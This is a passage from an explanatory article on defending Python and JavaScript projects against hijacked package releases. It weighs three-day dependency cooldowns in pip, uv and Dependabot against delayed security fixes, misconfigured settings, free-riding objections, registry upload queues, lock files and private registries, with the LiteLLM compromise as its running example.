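A team usually can't tell from the package alone whether the theft succeeded, so it makes sense to assume it did, even though that means a lot of work for what may be a false alarm.

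### Waiting a few days before installing

It is much easier to avoid the bad release in the first place, which is the purpose of a dependency cooldown. Here are the settings for a three-day wait in the two installers that PyPI covers:

```
# uv, in a project's pyproject.toml
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "P3D"

# pip 26.1 or newer, in pip.conf
[install]
uploaded-prior-to = P3D
```

"P3D" is a standard way to write "three days". The installer subtracts it from the current time and skips anything uploaded after that time. *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026) dates uv's support for relative periods like this to December 2025. pip 26.0, released in January 2026, accepted only fixed dates, which are good for recreating an old build but give no lasting protection unless someone keeps changing them. pip 26.1 added relative periods.

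With the three-day setting, an installer would have ignored LiteLLM 1.82.7 from its upload at 10:39 UTC on 24 March until 10:39 on 27 March. PyPI quarantined the project about two and a half hours after the upload, some 69 hours before the cooldown would have ended.

Most attacks of this kind are similarly short. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reconstructed 12 attacks on npm and PyPI in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day cooldown would have kept out 40. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown. None of the others stayed online longer than 2.5 days, so a three-day cooldown would have kept out as many as a seven-day one.

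William Woodruff, whose November 2025 blog post popularised cooldowns, got a less favourable result from ten well-known attacks. InfoQ (2026) reports that eight of the ten had a window of less than a week, and that a 14-day wait would have stopped all but one. Both samples consist of attacks that became famous rather than a random selection, and people probably notice a hijacked popular package faster than an obscure one. Ohm and colleagues' average of 209 days shows that a typosquat can outlast any reasonable cooldown.

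An attacker can also publish a release that does nothing harmful for a month. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* concedes that a cooldown does little against such dormant backdoors or against sabotage by a package's own maintainer. GitHub chose a three-day cooldown because a review of 21 attacks from 2018 to 2026 found that registries removed many of the malicious versions within hours.

### The cost to security fixes

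The installer can't distinguish a malicious release from an urgent fix, because both are new. The settings above would also delay a fix for a serious vulnerability by three days, while attackers study it.

Update tools handle this by treating security fixes separately. On 14 July 2026, Dependabot began waiting three days by default before opening an update. According to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026), the wait applies only to version updates, and security updates still open at once. For security updates, according to Nesbitt, Dependabot also makes the package managers pnpm and Yarn ignore any cooldown in the project's own settings, which could otherwise block the fix. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait automatically if the installed version has an advisory.

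With pip and uv, the user has to override the cooldown by hand, setting it to zero days ("P0D") for one install. That only helps someone who knows about the fix, so PyPI recommends combining a cooldown with a vulnerability scanner.

Dependabot's exemption also depends on an advisory. Until one exists, Dependabot treats a fix like any other release and makes it wait. For flaws whose advisories came through the NVD, GitHub's review typically finished 28 days after the release of the fix. In those cases the exemption would come too late to help, and the cooldown would delay the fix by the full three days. That is short compared with the median of 110 days for Java projects without Dependabot, but it matters more to a careful team that would otherwise have installed the fix the same afternoon.

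### Gaps in the settings

Few projects used cooldowns when they were optional. By the end of April 2026, ten months after Dependabot first offered the option, only 135 (9%) of the 1,462 repositories that Tanaka and colleagues examined had adopted one. Most chose seven days. Of the 75 that adopted one purely for security, 43 were responding to a warning from an automatic checking tool. None had dropped it entirely by the end of the study, so the delay seems to cause little trouble once it is in place. This is a good argument for the default that GitHub introduced in July.

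A cooldown can also fail without anyone noticing. Tanaka and colleagues found one repository whose owner had written `default: 4` where Dependabot expected `default-days: 4`, so the setting delayed nothing. Nesbitt counts at least 14 names for the setting across tools, which makes such mistakes likely. Tools also interpret it differently. Santos-Grueiro explains that recent versions of pnpm apply a one-day cooldown by default but will install a release less than a day old if no older one fits the requirement, unless the user sets the period explicitly.

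For GitHub Actions, the automated tasks through which attackers reached LiteLLM in March, Dependabot counts a release's age from the date of the code change instead of the date of publication. In Nesbitt's example, code written 100 days ago and released yesterday therefore passes a seven-day cooldown.

The most common gap is probably that a cooldown set in a project's file doesn't protect a developer who runs `pip install litellm` in another folder. Setting the cooldown for the whole machine closes this gap, and should also cover a coding agent that uses the same installer, unless the agent overrides it. The cooldown doesn't affect Docker images or model files, which don't come through pip or uv.

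### Does somebody have to go first?

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that cooldowns protect their users by relying on other people to be harmed first. People without a cooldown install the new release, some have their passwords stolen, and their complaints get the release removed before the cautious users' three days are up. If everyone waited, nobody would be left to notice the problem. In *on dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) is also sceptical and accepts only that cooldowns are easy.

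In carlana's discussion thread *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Woodruff agrees that cooldowns are a form of free-riding, but says that people who use them free-ride on security companies. He says these companies earn money by finding malware quickly and scan new releases whether or not anyone installs them. He cites LiteLLM as an attack that scanners found without needing victims.

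The March attack only partly supports his view. Automated scanners apparently flagged the release early, but a victim, Callum McMahon, still had to report it to PyPI.

Evidence from other attacks supports Woodruff more strongly. Heffner writes in *patch fast let it bake* that the security company Socket flagged the malicious axios release within about six minutes, and security firms were as quick with LiteLLM in October. Yet axios stayed up for about three hours and LiteLLM for nearly two, so most of the exposure in both cases came after a scanner had spotted the malware. A cooldown protects people during this period, and scanners would be just as fast if everyone used cooldowns.

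Universal cooldowns could still delay the discovery of some attacks, because fewer people would install new releases early. Some malware may appear harmless in a scanner's test environment and act maliciously only on a real machine.

Paterson would prefer an upload queue, in which the registry itself holds back each new release for a few days. During that time, security companies could scan the release, and the registry could notify all the maintainers, who would spot a release none of them had made. The queue would protect everyone, including people who have never heard of cooldowns. Debian, a version of Linux, already holds packages for 2 to 10 days before they reach its "testing" edition.

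Urgent fixes are again the difficulty, because a registry with a queue has to decide which releases may skip it, and attackers would try to pass theirs off as security fixes. Debian has a security team to handle this, but PyPI's small staff would face thousands of new files a day. Paterson suggests charging companies for faster reviews. According to Nesbitt, a modest version of the queue already exists at gem.coop, a community server for Ruby packages, where users can choose an address that holds back new releases for 48 hours.

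### Lock files and private registries

A lock file with hashes protects a project by keeping out any file whose checksum it doesn't list. PyPI recommends making one with `uv lock` or `pip-compile --generate-hashes`, and notes that the popular command `pip freeze` doesn't make a real lock file because it records only names and versions.

The protection lasts until somebody updates the lock file. If a developer had run `uv lock` at noon on 24 March with no cooldown, the tool could have recorded the malware's checksum as the correct one, and every later build would have accepted the malware and rejected anything else. A cooldown helps protect the update itself, so it works well with a lock file. For JavaScript, Douglas recommends `npm ci`, which needs a lock file, over `npm install`.

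Companies can also run a private registry between their machines and the public registries. It fetches packages from PyPI or npm, keeps copies and blocks any release on a malware list. Its records show which machines downloaded a package, so the company can list the victims, which PyPI can't do. However, it can block only releases that somebody has flagged. If it stored a bad release before it was flagged, the company has to delete that copy, or the private registry will keep supplying the malware after PyPI has removed it.

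| Situation | Lock file with hashes | Three-day cooldown | Private registry with a malware list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A bad version appears and nobody updates the project | Safe | Safe if removed within three days | Safe once someone flags it |
| A developer updates the project that day | Not safe | Safe if removed within three days | Safe once someone flags it |
| An agent installs a package outside the project | Not safe | Safe if the setting covers the machine and the registry removes it in time | Safe once flagged, if the machine can't reach PyPI directly |
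| Malware goes unnoticed for months | Safe only if locked to an earlier version | Not safe | Not safe |
| An urgent security fix appears | Someone must update the file | Needs an exemption | Available at once |

pnpm offers another check, which needs neither a delay nor a malware list. It can refuse a release that has weaker proof of origin than earlier releases of the same package, for example because somebody uploaded it by hand instead of through the project's usual automated process. Santos-Grueiro found that this rule would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, fewer than half as many as a one-day cooldown would have kept out. It would have missed the March attacks on LiteLLM and telnyx even if pip had offered it, because neither package had published such proof before. The rule also blocks a genuine security fix for `semver`, a JavaScript package with about a billion downloads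 a week, because a maintainer published the fix by hand.

A company can store approved models as well as packages in a private registry. This keeps out a publisher's later changes, but without a feed of model advisories, the company has no list to check its stored models against.
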